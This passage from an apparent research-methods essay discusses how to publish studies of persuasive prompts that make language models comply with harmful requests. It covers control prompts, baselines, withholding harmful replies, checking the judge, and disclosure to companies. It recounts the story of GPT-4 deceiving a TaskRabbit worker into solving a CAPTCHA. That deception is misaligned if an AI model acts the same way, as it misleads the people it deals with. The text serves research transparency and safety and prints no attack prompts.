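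Summerfield and colleagues concede that running every possible control could delay a study until newer models had made it outdated. Publishing in stages would probably solve this. A short report can establish that a weakness exists, and the larger experiment can follow before anyone names a technique as the cause.

### Sharing prompts that could be misused

Other researchers can't check a control prompt they haven't seen. In one widely repeated story, GPT-4 deceived a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit into solving a CAPTCHA. According to Summerfield and colleagues, a researcher had suggested the site and did the browsing for the model. The prompts and transcript are not public, so nobody outside can tell how much else the researcher suggested. But publishing every prompt that gets dangerous help from a model would also help people who want to misuse it.

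The simplest solution is to study harmless requests. Geng and colleagues used pairs of conflicting but harmless instructions, so they could publish all 400 framings, the instructions, the scoring prompts and their code. But results on harmless tasks may not apply to refusals.

For requests that do need protection, researchers can separate the persuasive wording from the request, as Geng and colleagues did for a different reason. Researchers could then publish every persuasive prompt and its control with a harmless request inserted, so that anyone could judge how well the two match, and share the original requests only with vetted teams.

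This works less well when the wording itself is dangerous. A wording that turns many kinds of refusal into compliance would be useful to an attacker whatever the request. One that raises compliance from 24% to 31% helps an attacker little more than a second attempt would. Whether to publish a wording should therefore depend on how much it raises compliance over the direct request, which is another reason to measure that baseline.

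Replies to harmful requests are usually riskier to publish than their labels. Jordan plans to release the 60 requests, the label for every conversation and the analysis code, but withhold the replies to the harmful benchmark prompts. Labels for individual conversations let other researchers recalculate the intervals or try another scoring rule, which is often impossible when studies keep only totals. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the available records of earlier ones were not detailed enough.

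To check the judge, a second team has to read a sample of the replies, not just the labels, under controlled access, perhaps at a government body such as the UK's AI Security Institute. The original researchers could also publish a cryptographic hash of their prompt file, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. Readers would then know that both teams had used the same prompts without seeing them.

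Researchers who find a serious weakness should normally tell the company before they publish, but the company may then fix the model or add a filter, and nobody outside the company will be able to reproduce the result. A second team should therefore repeat the test before the fix, or the company should keep the old snapshot and its settings available to approved researchers.
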